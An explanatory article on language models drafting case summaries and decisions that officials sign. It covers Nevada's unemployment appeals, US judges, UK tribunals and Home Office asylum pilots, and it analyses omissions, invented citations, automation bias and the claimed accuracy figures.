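# AI-drafted case summaries and decisions that officials sign

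## What does the model write, and what does the official sign?

An AI-drafted decision is an official decision whose text a language model writes, wholly or partly, and which a person with legal authority then reads and signs. A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece from patterns in a very large body of writing; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Since 2024, benefit agencies, courts, police forces and insurers have begun to put case files through these models. In some offices the model only summarizes the file, while in others it also proposes who should win and drafts the reasons.

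An "approver" is the person whose signature makes the text official, such as a caseworker, a judge, a referee, a police officer or a claims handler. The usual safeguard, called a human in the loop, is a rule that a person must review and approve each output before it takes effect. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry about a tool for unemployment appeals, presents this rule as fundamental to the tool's design and says that referees keep full authority over every case.

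### One appeal, from hearing to signature

In an invented case, a hotel fires a cook named Pell after he misses three shifts. The state unemployment office denies him benefits for misconduct, and he appeals. The state, also invented, defines misconduct as deliberate disregard of the employer's interests, so much of the appeal depends on whether Pell tried to tell the hotel about his absence. Pell says he texted his supervisor from the hospital where his daughter was a patient, and a screenshot of the text is on page 31 of a 60-page file. The supervisor doesn't remember a text, and under the staff handbook employees are supposed to phone.

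His appeal follows roughly the steps in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*: a video hearing, a transcript, a comparison with law and past cases, a recommended decision, and a check by the referee.

At the hearing, people choose the information. Pell and the hotel choose their evidence, and an appeals referee, who will later be the approver, chooses the questions.

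Speech-recognition software then turns the recording into a transcript. The transcript unintentionally leaves out tone and hesitation, and the software gets some words wrong. "I did text her" and "I didn't text her" sound similar over a bad connection, and the second could lose Pell his case. A material error is a false, missing or misleading statement that could change the outcome.

A search program then compares the case with a database and retrieves the best matches for the model to use. Engineers call this pairing of search and model retrieval-augmented generation. In Nevada's design, the database holds state unemployment law and earlier appeals, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits*. Agency staff choose what goes into the database, and a matching score determines which few passages the model receives for Pell's appeal. If the search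 misses the one precedent on text messages, the model writes without it, and nothing in the finished draft shows that it is missing.

The software now assembles a prompt, which is the complete text that goes into the model. It contains standing instructions, followed by the transcript, the exhibits and the retrieved passages. The instructions might call for a summary of at most 200 words, a view on whether the employer has proved misconduct, and a citation to the statute. A template supplies the headings and stock phrases of the decision letter. In Pell's state, agency lawyers and a contractor's engineers wrote the instructions and the template months before his hearing, but their choices still affected what information went into the draft in his case. For example, the model writes a different paragraph under the heading "Policy violated" than under "Reason for absence".

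The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, drawing on Herbert Simon, called choices of this sort decision premises, meaning decisions that are treated as given in later ones. Grothe-Hammer (2022), in *The Communicative Constitution of the World*, lists the broad kinds that Luhmann distinguished: lines of communication and command, programs such as rules and goals, and the selection of personnel. A prompt fits well among the programs, but it is an unusual one because a referee who works under it every day may never have read it.

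The model generates a case summary from the prompt, choosing what to include in a short text that the approver reads before deciding, in place of the longer file. It might write, "The claimant missed three shifts without phoning in, as the handbook requires. He says that he texted a supervisor from the hospital where his daughter was a patient." It could as easily write, "With his daughter in hospital, the claimant texted his supervisor, he says, about the three shifts he would miss. The handbook requires a phone call." The two versions report the same facts but leave a reader with different impressions of Pell. They differ in framing, which is wording, order or emphasis that changes how the same facts strike a reader. Both versions also leave out the screenshot, the only evidence that supports his word against the supervisor's. A relevant fact that is in the file but not in the summary is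 an omission.

The model then proposes an outcome (deny benefits) and drafts reasons for the approver to adopt. It selects which findings and legal passages to cite from those the earlier steps supplied. The order of the template matters because each word the model generates depends on the words before it. If the template puts the outcome first, the reasons the model generates will depend on that outcome.

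When the referee reviews the draft, a person is again choosing the information, because she decides how many of the 60 pages to open. She has a large advantage because she heard Pell speak. Carl Stanfield, chief information officer at the Nevada department, likewise told Route Fifty that referees know what to look for because they took part in the hearing. But in some offices, the approver never met the claimant and can check the summary only against the file it replaces.

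Then she signs, and in law the text is hers.

### Four products, and the room each leaves

Approvers receive four kinds of AI-drafted documents, which leave them very different amounts of work to do. People often speak of "AI summaries" and "AI decisions" as if they were a single technology.

| Product | What it contains | What the approver still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The words of the hearing or interview | Weigh the evidence, find the rule, decide, write the reasons |
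| Case summary | A short text in place of the file | Find the rule, decide, write the reasons, and go back to the file for anything missing |
| Draft rationale | Reasons for a decision | Test the reasons, then adopt, amend or replace them |
| Draft decision | A proposed outcome with its draft rationale, ready to sign | Agree or disagree |

The approver can also decide the case herself and then ask the model to draft only the rationale. A draft decision, by contrast, contains the model's first attempt at both the outcome and the rationale.

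Utah's unemployment office, for example, seems to have stopped at the second row. The vendor's press release, Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), describes case summaries, timelines and "relevant legal insights" for adjudicators and mentions no proposed outcome. On paper, that leaves the adjudicator far more discretion than Nevada's recommended decision does. But the tool also gathers information from claimants through an automated conversation, so software helps determine what goes into the file before it is summarised. An adjudicator who writes the whole decision herself may still be relying on answers to questions that no colleague chose.

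### Why a summary can omit or invent

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, given the prompt and the text generated so far. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's internal numbers, which developers adjust during training, first until the model predicts existing text well and then so that it gives the kind of answers people rate as helpful. A summary of Pell's file is therefore text that the model computes as likely, given the file. It is usually accurate, because when a file describes missed shifts, a summary that mentions them is more likely than one that doesn't.

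A 200-word summary of a 60-page file has to leave out nearly everything. What stays in depends on the model's training and the prompt, which may not select what matters legally. For example, if a screenshot takes up one line of an exhibit list and an argument about a handbook fills ten pages of transcript, a summary that gives each item space in proportion to its length will focus on the handbook, even if the screenshot matters more to the decision. Some information is also left out because the document containing it never reached the model.

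The model invents details for a related reason. Decision letters normally contain dates, section numbers and findings on each disputed point, so the model is likely to write them even when the file does not supply them. It may produce a plausible but wrong section number in much the same way as it produces a correct one. The basic procedure does not check the finished sentence against the file. Engineers can add such a check or require a page reference for each statement, and retrieval helps by giving the model the text of the real statute. None of these measures removes the problem entirely. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that when the state tested its tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director said that his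 staff had fixed both faults.

### Signing another person's draft

Officials have long signed words that someone else wrote. Justices of the United States Supreme Court have employed law clerks since the 1880s, and clerks in many American courts now write first drafts of opinions. In the federal courts of appeals, staff attorneys, who work for the whole court rather than one judge, prepare memoranda and proposed rulings in cases that judges decide without oral argument. In ministries, a junior official drafts and a senior official signs, often without having opened the annexes. Courts have ruled on how far an official may rely on a subordinate's summary when making a decision, and those rulings now also bear on machine drafts.

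*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first edition 1958) popularized the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone examines a body of evidence, draws a conclusion and passes on the conclusion in place of the evidence. The person who receives it no longer sees the doubts that were plain in the evidence, and can hardly check the conclusion without that evidence. In Pell's file, a supervisor does not remember a text, but a screenshot appears to show one. In the draft, this becomes "The claimant failed to notify his employer." Whoever wrote that sentence has settled the hardest question in the appeal, and may have no authority to settle any of it.

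Luhmann gave uncertainty absorption a chapter of its own in *Organization and Decision*, and *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations*, by Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, found that the concepts in March and Simon's book still resonate with scholars. But scholars have been much slower to test the book's propositions than to cite them, so uncertainty absorption is better taken as a description of a mechanism than as an effect of known size. It is also not a defect in itself, since no minister could read every file in the ministry, and an organisation in which nobody accepted a colleague's conclusions would decide very little.

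So a fair comparison sets the model beside the clerk, and not beside an ideal judge who reads everything. Three differences stand out.

One difference between a clerk and a model is uniformity. A clerk who undervalues text messages as evidence affects only one judge's cases, for a year or two, and the clerk in the next office may overvalue them. The model uses one prompt for every appeal in the state. If that prompt makes the summaries overemphasize handbook violations, it does so in all of them, and no referee will notice by comparing notes with a colleague. The Supreme Court has a similar practice. Since the 1970s a group of justices has shared a single clerk's memorandum on each petition for review, and critics object to it on similar grounds. Uniformity also means that an agency that finds a fault in a prompt can correct it everywhere at once.

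The approver also cannot question the drafter as she could a colleague. If a referee asks a clerk why the screenshot is missing from the summary, the clerk may remember thinking it unimportant, or may admit to skipping the exhibits. She learns something about the rest of the draft from either answer. If she asks a model the same question, it generates a plausible reply that may not describe how the summary was produced. The model may find the screenshot at once if she asks for it, but she has to know it exists to ask.

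Cost is the third difference, and possibly the largest. A clerk's working hours used to limit the number of drafts that reached a judge, and a draft that took two days to write was some evidence that somebody had spent that time with the file. A model's draft costs almost nothing and takes a minute or two, however thick the file. Reading becomes the expensive part of the process, and the obvious way for an agency under pressure to clear a backlog to save money is to spend less time on it.

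### What the rule leaves open

Anchoring and automation bias make this more than a matter of time. Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or proposal on a person's later judgement. If a draft orders Pell to repay $1,800, a referee who would have decided on $600 unaided may lower it only to $1,500 and feel that she has been strict. Anchoring can affect even a referee who checks carefully, and it can happen with a human's draft as well as a machine's. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Junggab Son, a computer scientist who reviewed the Nevada contract for The Nevada Independent, worried that reviewers could trust the tool too much.

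Officials can fall into either habit without being lazy. In *From Shakespeare to Simon*, Slovic (1972) argued from the experiments of his day that people rely on simple, effort-saving strategies because their memory and attention are limited, and that in some situations these strategies produce good decisions. Accepting a draft because the last forty were right is one such strategy, but it fails when the forty-first is wrong and looks just like the others.

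The human-in-the-loop rule requires a named person to sign the decision and answer for the result. But it doesn't establish whether the referee, the model, the engineers who set up the search, or the lawyers who wrote the prompt shaped that decision.

Nobody can settle that from signatures alone, so researchers and agencies measure what approvers do to the drafts, in several different ways. Suppose Pell's referee signs 100 draft decisions in a month. She changes the wording of 40, so her edit rate is 40 per cent. Some studies count the share of words changed instead, which gives a much lower number for the same work. She reverses the outcome of 3, so her override rate is 3 per cent. Ten of the drafts contained one material error each, and she found and corrected 4 of those errors. Her error detection rate is therefore also 40 per cent, and six people are left with a faulty decision that she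 signed. The agency can get the edit and override rates from its own system, but somebody has to check the case files to work out the error detection rate.

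## Where are models drafting case files and decisions?

Most of the systems that agencies and courts had described by late 2026 do less than the one in Pell's appeal. They produce summaries, timelines or lists of issues and leave the outcome to the approver. Nevada's unemployment agency goes further, as do some American judges, who have a model draft the ruling after they decide the case. Asylum caseworkers at the British Home Office and police officers writing up body-camera footage also use machine drafts, as later sections describe. The table lists five systems at different stages.

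| System | What the model drafts | Who signs | Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, unemployment appeals | A decision with reasons | Appeals referee | In use by September 2026, after long testing | Contract minimum of 90 per cent |
| Utah, unemployment claims | Case summaries and timelines | Adjudicator | In use by March 2026 | No figure in the vendor's announcement |
| Los Angeles County Superior Court, certain civil motions | Research answers, help with rulings | Judge | One-year pilot, announced March 2026 | Court still evaluating |
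| Florida's 14th Circuit | Legal analysis, help with orders | Judge | Test on old and active cases | "Very positive" first results, no figure |
| UK immigration tribunals | Case outlines, summaries, issue lists, parts of the decision template | Tribunal judge | Judges trained and free to use it | No figure reported |

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

When Christopher Sewell took over Nevada's employment agency in 2023, more than 40,000 unemployment appeals were waiting for a decision. Each needed a referee who knew the law, and the agency was short of staff. In The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* (June 2024), Stanfield, the agency's technology chief, said that reviewing a hearing and writing the decision took three hours on average, compared with five minutes for Google's model. That August, the state's Board of Examiners,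 a panel of the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state, approved a $1 million contract with Google. American City and County's *Nevada has a large backlog of unemployment benefits appeals* (2024) quoted a memo in which a state official called the technology "well-established" but acknowledged "limited prior deployments" in the same sentence.

Most of the backlog was gone before the tool could have helped. In September 2024, months before the launch, Sewell told Gizmodo that fewer than 5,000 cases remained. Later accounts of the project tend not to separate the backlog's decline from the tool's effects. For example, Stanfield told Route Fifty in May 2025 that the agency was "pretty much caught up" in an interview about the time AI had saved.

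It is also unclear when referees began using the tool. In that interview, Stanfield said it was already in use, with the model taking two minutes to produce a decision and the referee three to five minutes to check it. A month later Timothy Galluzi, the state's chief information officer, claimed a 30-fold increase in review speed, according to CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025). In its award entry that year, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation listed decision times "reduced by up to 75%". But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that the agency had not yet rolled out the tool, because it was not accurate enough. The earlier figures probably came from tests or a limited trial, although officials presented them as results.

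The speed claims also refer to different things. Cutting the time by 75 per cent makes a process four times as fast, which matches the state's estimate for appeals as a whole. A 30-fold gain is roughly what you get by dividing three hours of writing by six minutes of drafting and checking. The award entry also cites "external validation" of the agency's timeliness by the Department of Justice, although the Department of Labor sets the federal time limits for unemployment appeals.

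The firmest accuracy figure comes from the contract, which required Google's system to reach a 90 per cent success rate, meaning that state workers judged nine in ten of its decisions correct. The state wanted the actual rate to be a bit higher. A system that only just met the contract would give referees 100 wrong decisions in every 1,000 appeals, and the referees would have to find them. It is unclear whether a draft with the right outcome but the wrong statute would count as a success. The old appeals that staff used for testing are also an imperfect check if the correct answer is whatever a referee decided at the time, because some of those decisions were presumably wrong.

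CDO Magazine gives the tool's accuracy as 99.99 per cent, or one error in 10,000. To support that figure with the usual 95 per cent confidence, staff would have to check about 30,000 drafts and find no errors, but by September 2024 the agency had run only dozens of tests. The figure may refer to a narrower step, such as copying names and dates correctly. It can't be the share of decisions the tool gets right, because nine months later the agency was still holding the tool back for inaccuracy. In March 2026 Sewell said that teaching the model to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought".

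By then the estimated time for the referee's review had also grown. An agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes, several times what Stanfield had described. With five minutes for the draft, the total is 15 to 35 minutes per appeal, still far less than three hours. But officials also said that a simple case takes as little as ten minutes without AI, so the tool saves no time in simple cases and may add some.

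The saving therefore comes from the long cases, where the referee has the most to check. Stanfield said a hearing can last up to five hours. At an ordinary speaking pace, that produces about 45,000 words of transcript, and the referee could read perhaps a sixth of it in half an hour. She heard the testimony, so she doesn't need to read it all, but she would be checking much of the draft against her memory. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the agency would get the savings it wanted only "if the review is very cursory". Shah seems to be right about the longest appeals. On the agency's later figures, her claim is too strong for an average appeal, because a careful half-hour review still takes much less than three hours.

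As of March 2026, the agency had spent $1.1 million of the rollout's total cost of $2.6 million. If a referee's hour costs the state $60 (an assumed figure) and the tool saves two and a half hours on an average appeal, it would have to draft about 17,000 decisions to pay for itself. That could take a while now that the pandemic backlog is gone. The agency has dropped a separate plan to use AI for invoices because it didn't deliver the expected benefits.

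A referee who agrees with a draft signs and issues it. If the referee disagrees and revises it, the agency investigates the discrepancy, Sewell told Gizmodo. This gives the engineers a useful record of faults, but it also means that a referee can avoid an inquiry by agreeing with the draft. Stanfield described a governance committee that would watch for invented facts and bias, meeting weekly while engineers tuned the model and quarterly once it went live. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, pointed out that a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. If a referee adopts an invented fact from a draft, a court may therefore be unable to overturn the decision.

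Lyle (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* that the agency had begun using the tool by September 2026. Dina Neal, a state senator, said that nobody had reviewed cases where the system had failed or automation bias might have occurred. She wants to know how many errors needed a human response and didn't get one, which is close to asking for the error detection rate. A legislative committee has approved her request for a bill on AI in state and local government, for the session that opens in February 2027. Its chair, Edgar Flores, said lawmakers had heard of people who were denied benefits and couldn't reach a person during their appeal. It is unclear whether the drafting tool played any part in those cases. The agency does not need claimants' consent to run their appeals through the model.

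Utah moved much faster than Nevada. Novatio Solutions says it took Utah's adjudication assistant from concept to production in nine weeks, whereas Nevada needed about 19 months to get from contract to planned rollout. Part of the reason is surely that Utah's model does less, summarizing cases rather than proposing decisions. A case summary has no single correct version, so staff can't mark it right or wrong as they can a decision, and an agency can easily launch a summary tool without agreeing on a test it must pass. Patrick Frost of Utah's Department of Workforce Services said the project had "the potential" to reduce follow-up calls to claimants, a hope about workload that doesn't address whether the summaries are right.

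### Judges in the United States

American judges often decide for themselves whether to use AI, and many don't announce it. The best count of federal judges who use it comes from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, drawing about the same share from each group, and 112 replied.

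About 62 per cent of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 per cent did so daily or weekly. Research was the main use, at 30 per cent. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reported the rest of the breakdown:

| Use of AI in judicial work | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Summarising text or audio | 7.3% |
| Preparing timelines | 5.5% |
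| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions or judgments | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The 1.8 per cent figure represents two judges, and the 7.3 per cent figure represents eight. The researchers give an overall margin of error of about nine percentage points, but that applies to shares near one half. For two judges out of about 110, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.2 per cent to a little over 6 per cent. So the number of federal judges who were drafting rulings with AI in late 2025 could have been between a handful and about a hundred. Even that range assumes that the judges who replied resemble the nearly four in five who didn't, and that they answered candidly. A judge might hesitate to tell researchers that AI helps to "make decisions", even in an anonymous survey.

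The figure for judges also leaves out drafts that reach them through their staff. Several respondents weren't sure what their clerks did with AI. One described a clerk who wrote a memo herself and then, out of curiosity, had a model write its own version. Of the 11 cases the model cited, 10 were fake. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, and almost a quarter had no official policy.

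In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued documents that cited nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to plaintiffs. Wu (2026) reports in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* that the judges blamed a clerk and an intern who had used AI. In both cases the lawyers caught the errors that the judge had missed. That safeguard requires lawyers who read the ruling closely and know the case law, so a claimant like Pell, who may have no lawyer, could not count on it. Neals has since barred generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers.

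Judges who openly draft with AI say they make the decision first. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told Wu that he sometimes has a model draft the ruling after he has decided the case, in areas of law he knows well. But he also has the model prepare a timeline from the filings, and before a hearing he may ask it for questions to put to an attorney or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. The model has therefore influenced what he has read by the time he decides. A list of one side's weaknesses is useful, but it also frames the case unless the judge asks for the other side's as well.

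Christopher Patterson, chief judge of Florida's 14th Circuit, described an AI draft as a starting point that a judge can "plus up" with facts, case law and findings. Adding to a draft this way is natural, and much easier than noticing what should be removed. His court is testing tools on both old and active cases. The old cases allow a comparison between the tools' drafts and rulings that judges wrote unaided, which would be worth publishing.

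Judges in Los Angeles are testing an AI tool for courts from the start-up Learned Hand, in a pilot limited to certain civil motions. Samantha Jessner, one of the judges in the pilot, uses the tool mainly for research, though she also uses AI to help draft rulings. The company says that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use its product, but its count doesn't separate courts that use it for legal research from those that use it to draft rulings. Michael Navin, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts, said that adoption was "real, but it's early".

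None of these judges gave an error rate for the drafts. The nearest published evidence concerns legal research. In 2024, researchers at Stanford and Yale tested AI research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and got incorrect or misleading answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of their questions. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, whose AI research product was the most widely used tool in the survey of federal judges. Both companies told Wu that their tools had improved significantly since then, which is plausible because the underlying models are now much better. The study is therefore a poor guide to error rates in late 2026, but it does show that retrieval from a legal database did not prevent errors in products lawyers were already paying for.

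### Copilot in British tribunals

The British judiciary has taken a more centralised approach than the American courts. Judges can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat on the judiciary's own system, and immigration tribunals have gone furthest in using it to help decide cases. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that training materials for judges cover using it to produce case outlines, an index and summary of the evidence bundle, a timeline and a list of the issues in dispute. The model can then use the list of issues to fill in a decision template. Judges must not use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for the judgment.

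HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the courts, described the tool more narrowly. It said the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate, and that AI does not contribute to weighing evidence or arguments. Transcription is probably the least risky part of the work. The list of issues matters more, and the ban on analysis is hard to apply to it.

In an invented asylum appeal, a man says that the police in his country arrested him because they took him for a member of a banned party, which he denies ever having joined. If the model lists the issue as "whether the appellant was a member of the party", the judge will find that he wasn't, and the template will lead towards a refusal. But refugee law also protects people whose persecutors wrongly attribute a political opinion to them, so the appeal depends on what the police thought. Although nobody asked the model to weigh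 any evidence, it left out the issue on which the evidence mattered, so the template had no heading for it. A judge who knows refugee law would very likely notice the omission in a case this simple, but it would be easier to miss in a bundle of several hundred pages with two or three grounds of appeal.

A Nevada referee hears the claimant before reading the draft, but a tribunal judge can read the AI-drafted outline before the hearing. Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, presented this in a training video as an advantage because judges arrive better prepared. That may well be true, but an omission from the outline can also affect which questions the judge asks, and therefore what evidence the hearing produces.

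Judges may also use Copilot after writing a decision, to check how fully it deals with the evidence and submissions and to identify omissions. This is one of the more promising uses, since the judge has already done the reasoning and the model can only add to her list of things to consider. Checking the decision against the original bundle would be better than checking it against a summary, because a summary that left out the point about the police would not reveal that the decision had left it out too.

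The pressure to use these tools is considerable. Eastern Eye reported a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the figure a year earlier. Judges have two weeks after a hearing to deliver a decision. Barristers and AI experts told the paper that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring before wider use.

Judge Christopher McNall's decision in *VP Evans v HMRC*, a 2025 dispute over whether the tax authority should disclose more documents, includes a rare account of how he used AI to produce it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The use of AI in legal judgments* (2025) treats the case as an example of how judges may approach such tools. He had Copilot summarise the documents, used the summaries as a first draft and confirmed that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research, as Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* reported. He considered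 the case suitable because the parties had set out their positions entirely in writing, he had heard no evidence, and he did not have to decide whether anybody was honest.

By those criteria most asylum appeals are unsuitable, because so many depend on whether the judge believes the appellant. McNall was not setting a rule for other tribunals, and he noted that judges generally have no duty to describe their preparatory work. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* quotes him as saying that it seemed appropriate to do so in this case. If a judge uses AI without disclosing it, the decision won't show it, so published judgments can't be used to measure how common the practice is.

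Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, has described three uses of AI in judgments, and in each the judge decides the substance before using the model. In 2023 he became the first British judge known to have written part of a judgment with ChatGPT, which he called "jolly useful". He said that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reported that by May 2026 he was uploading finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to look for inconsistencies. He hinted that having it write rulings from scratch would go too far. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reported that he has also described judges using AI to suggest changes when anonymising judgments, particularly in family law.

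The immigration tribunals reverse that order, and national policy allows either order. The judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in October 2026. Under the statement, AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" or displace judicial reasoning, and the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work, as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). A single steering group will oversee all new tools and pilots. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) describes pilots that range from document summarisation to transcription.

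The Ministry of Justice plans to try AI assistants in criminal courts to analyse case material, research the law and identify cases that are ready for trial, according to *England*, a report by Scottish Legal News. The jury decides the verdict in a contested Crown Court trial, so an assistant would have less direct influence there than in a tribunal. It could still affect sentencing and rulings on evidence, which the judge decides.

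### Other courts, and arbitration

Courts in Brazil and China have built AI drafting into their own systems. Brazil has tens of millions of pending cases, and its Supreme Federal Court introduced a tool named MARIA in December 2024. The tool drafts the short summary that heads a ruling, the section of some appeals that recounts the history of the case, and a first analysis of certain complaints. In Shenzhen, the Intermediate People's Court began using a system built on a large language model in June 2024. Court officials said that it covered 85 steps in handling a case, from filing to drafting the judgment. China's Supreme People's Court had barred AI from deciding cases in place of a judge in 2022, so the Shenzhen judge is an approver in the same sense as the Nevada referee. These lists of functions don't show how much the tools are used, or how many judgments in either country begin as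 machine drafts.

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes, uses a model to draft decisions, as Nevada does. In November 2025 it began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone. The model analyses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it, revises it where necessary and signs it. Because the arbitrator hears no witnesses, they can check the draft only against the file.

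Two features make up for some of that. The parties agree to the process, whereas a Nevada claimant has no choice. The parties can also review the model's summary of their claims and correct it before the case goes further. Pell would have seen at once that his summary left out the screenshot. Since he is the person best placed to notice and would check it for free, it is surprising that unemployment agencies have not used this kind of review more. The review works less well for claimants who read poorly or don't know which facts matter in law.

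### Insurers

Insurers automated claims long before language models existed, and much of what people call AI in insurance writes no text. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that the company accepted for it, and doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine tests. The case is not evidence about AI drafts, because no language model took part, but it shows that a company can require a doctor's signature on every denial and still get almost no review.

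Language models have entered claims handling partly through correspondence. Allstate's chief information officer told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that generative AI was writing most of the emails its representatives sent about claims, and that staff still checked them for accuracy. The same software can write emails that involve no decision, such as a request for a repair estimate, and emails that explain why the insurer will pay only part of a bill, which are close to draft rationales.

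Regulators' figures are too broad to show how often insurers use models to draft claim summaries or denial letters. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together American state regulators, surveyed 93 health insurers and reported in 2025 that 84 per cent used AI or machine learning. That figure includes older statistical methods, such as scores that flag possible fraud, so an insurer could be counted even if it never used a model to write text.

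## What happened when asylum caseworkers were given machine summaries?

The British Home Office, the interior ministry that decides asylum claims, has released more evidence about its AI summaries than any agency or court described so far. It published an evaluation of two pilots in April 2025. Campaigners and members of Parliament have since obtained further, less favourable figures.

An asylum caseworker decides whether Britain should protect a person who says it is too dangerous to go home. Usually the same caseworker interviews the claimant and later writes the decision. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports a survey in which 73 per cent of caseworkers said they always or often worked this way. For many of them, then, a summary is a reminder of an interview they conducted.

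The ministry's first tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. The second, Asylum Policy Search, is a chat interface that finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in each country. Neither proposes an outcome. Both run on GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the product of a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so it is old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer model might well make fewer mistakes.

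A fault in one tool can carry over into the other. If the summary for the invented man whom the police mistook for a party member says only that he never joined, the caseworker may ask the search tool how the country treats members, when she needed to ask how it treats suspected members. Open Rights Group also calls the search tool's output "summaries of summaries", because the country notes already condense other material and are slow to change. A caseworker who reads the notes herself may also find them out of date, but there is one layer fewer between her and the evidence.

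### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who had a tool with colleagues who didn't.

| | Asylum Case Summarisation | Asylum Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with and without the tool | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
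| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

The ministry picked the offices because they were available, and caseworkers logged their own times. Those with summaries took 23 minutes less on average to review a transcript, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The search tool saved 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when the caseworker wrote the decision. The two tools' savings add up to an hour per case, but the pilots took place in different offices, so nobody tested the tools together.

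The 23 minutes also leave out the time other people spent on the summaries. A technical specialist, whose job includes checking the quality of asylum work, reviewed each summary for accuracy before a caseworker saw it. The specialists rejected 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the ordinary way. A specialist can't tell whether a summary is complete without knowing what is in the transcript. If each check took more than 23 minutes, which seems likely for a long interview, the pilot used more staff time than it saved.

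The survey percentages come from very few people. After the first phase of the summarisation pilot, 26 of the 60 caseworkers with the tool replied. Six of them, the reported "23 per cent", were not fully confident in the summaries. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 42 per cent, assuming the 34 who didn't reply felt the same way as those who did. Only six people answered the survey after the second phase, and the Home Office left out their answers. Critics and ministers have since quoted the 23 per cent without giving the number of respondents.

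Eleven of the 26 felt that the summary gave them the right amount of information. One complaint was that it didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, and some interviewees said they saved little time as a result. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubts the sentence "he said that the police released him after two days" has to search the whole transcript for its source, so she has a reason to let small doubts go. The search tool did give references, and users found its information and references sufficient for 82 per cent of their queries.

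### What the pilots could have detected

The Home Office concluded that the summarisation tool did not affect the quality of decisions. But specialists removed the summaries they found faulty before caseworkers in the pilot could use them, so the conclusion applies, at best, to caseworkers who receive checked summaries. For the same reason, the pilot could not measure what share of errors caseworkers would catch. The Home Office could have measured this safely on closed cases by giving caseworkers the rejected summaries with the transcripts and counting how many faults they found.

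The pilot was also too small to rule out a large effect on who gets asylum. Suppose every logged case ended in a grant or a refusal, and about half were grants. With 334 cases in one group and 95 in the other, the standard error of the difference between the two grant rates is √(0.25/334 + 0.25/95), or about 5.8 percentage points. A real change would have to be about 2.8 times that, or 16 points, for the pilot to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the summaries led caseworkers to refuse an extra 100 of every 1,000 claimants, a pilot of this size would miss the change about six times in ten. The search tool's pilot had more even groups and the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 13 points.

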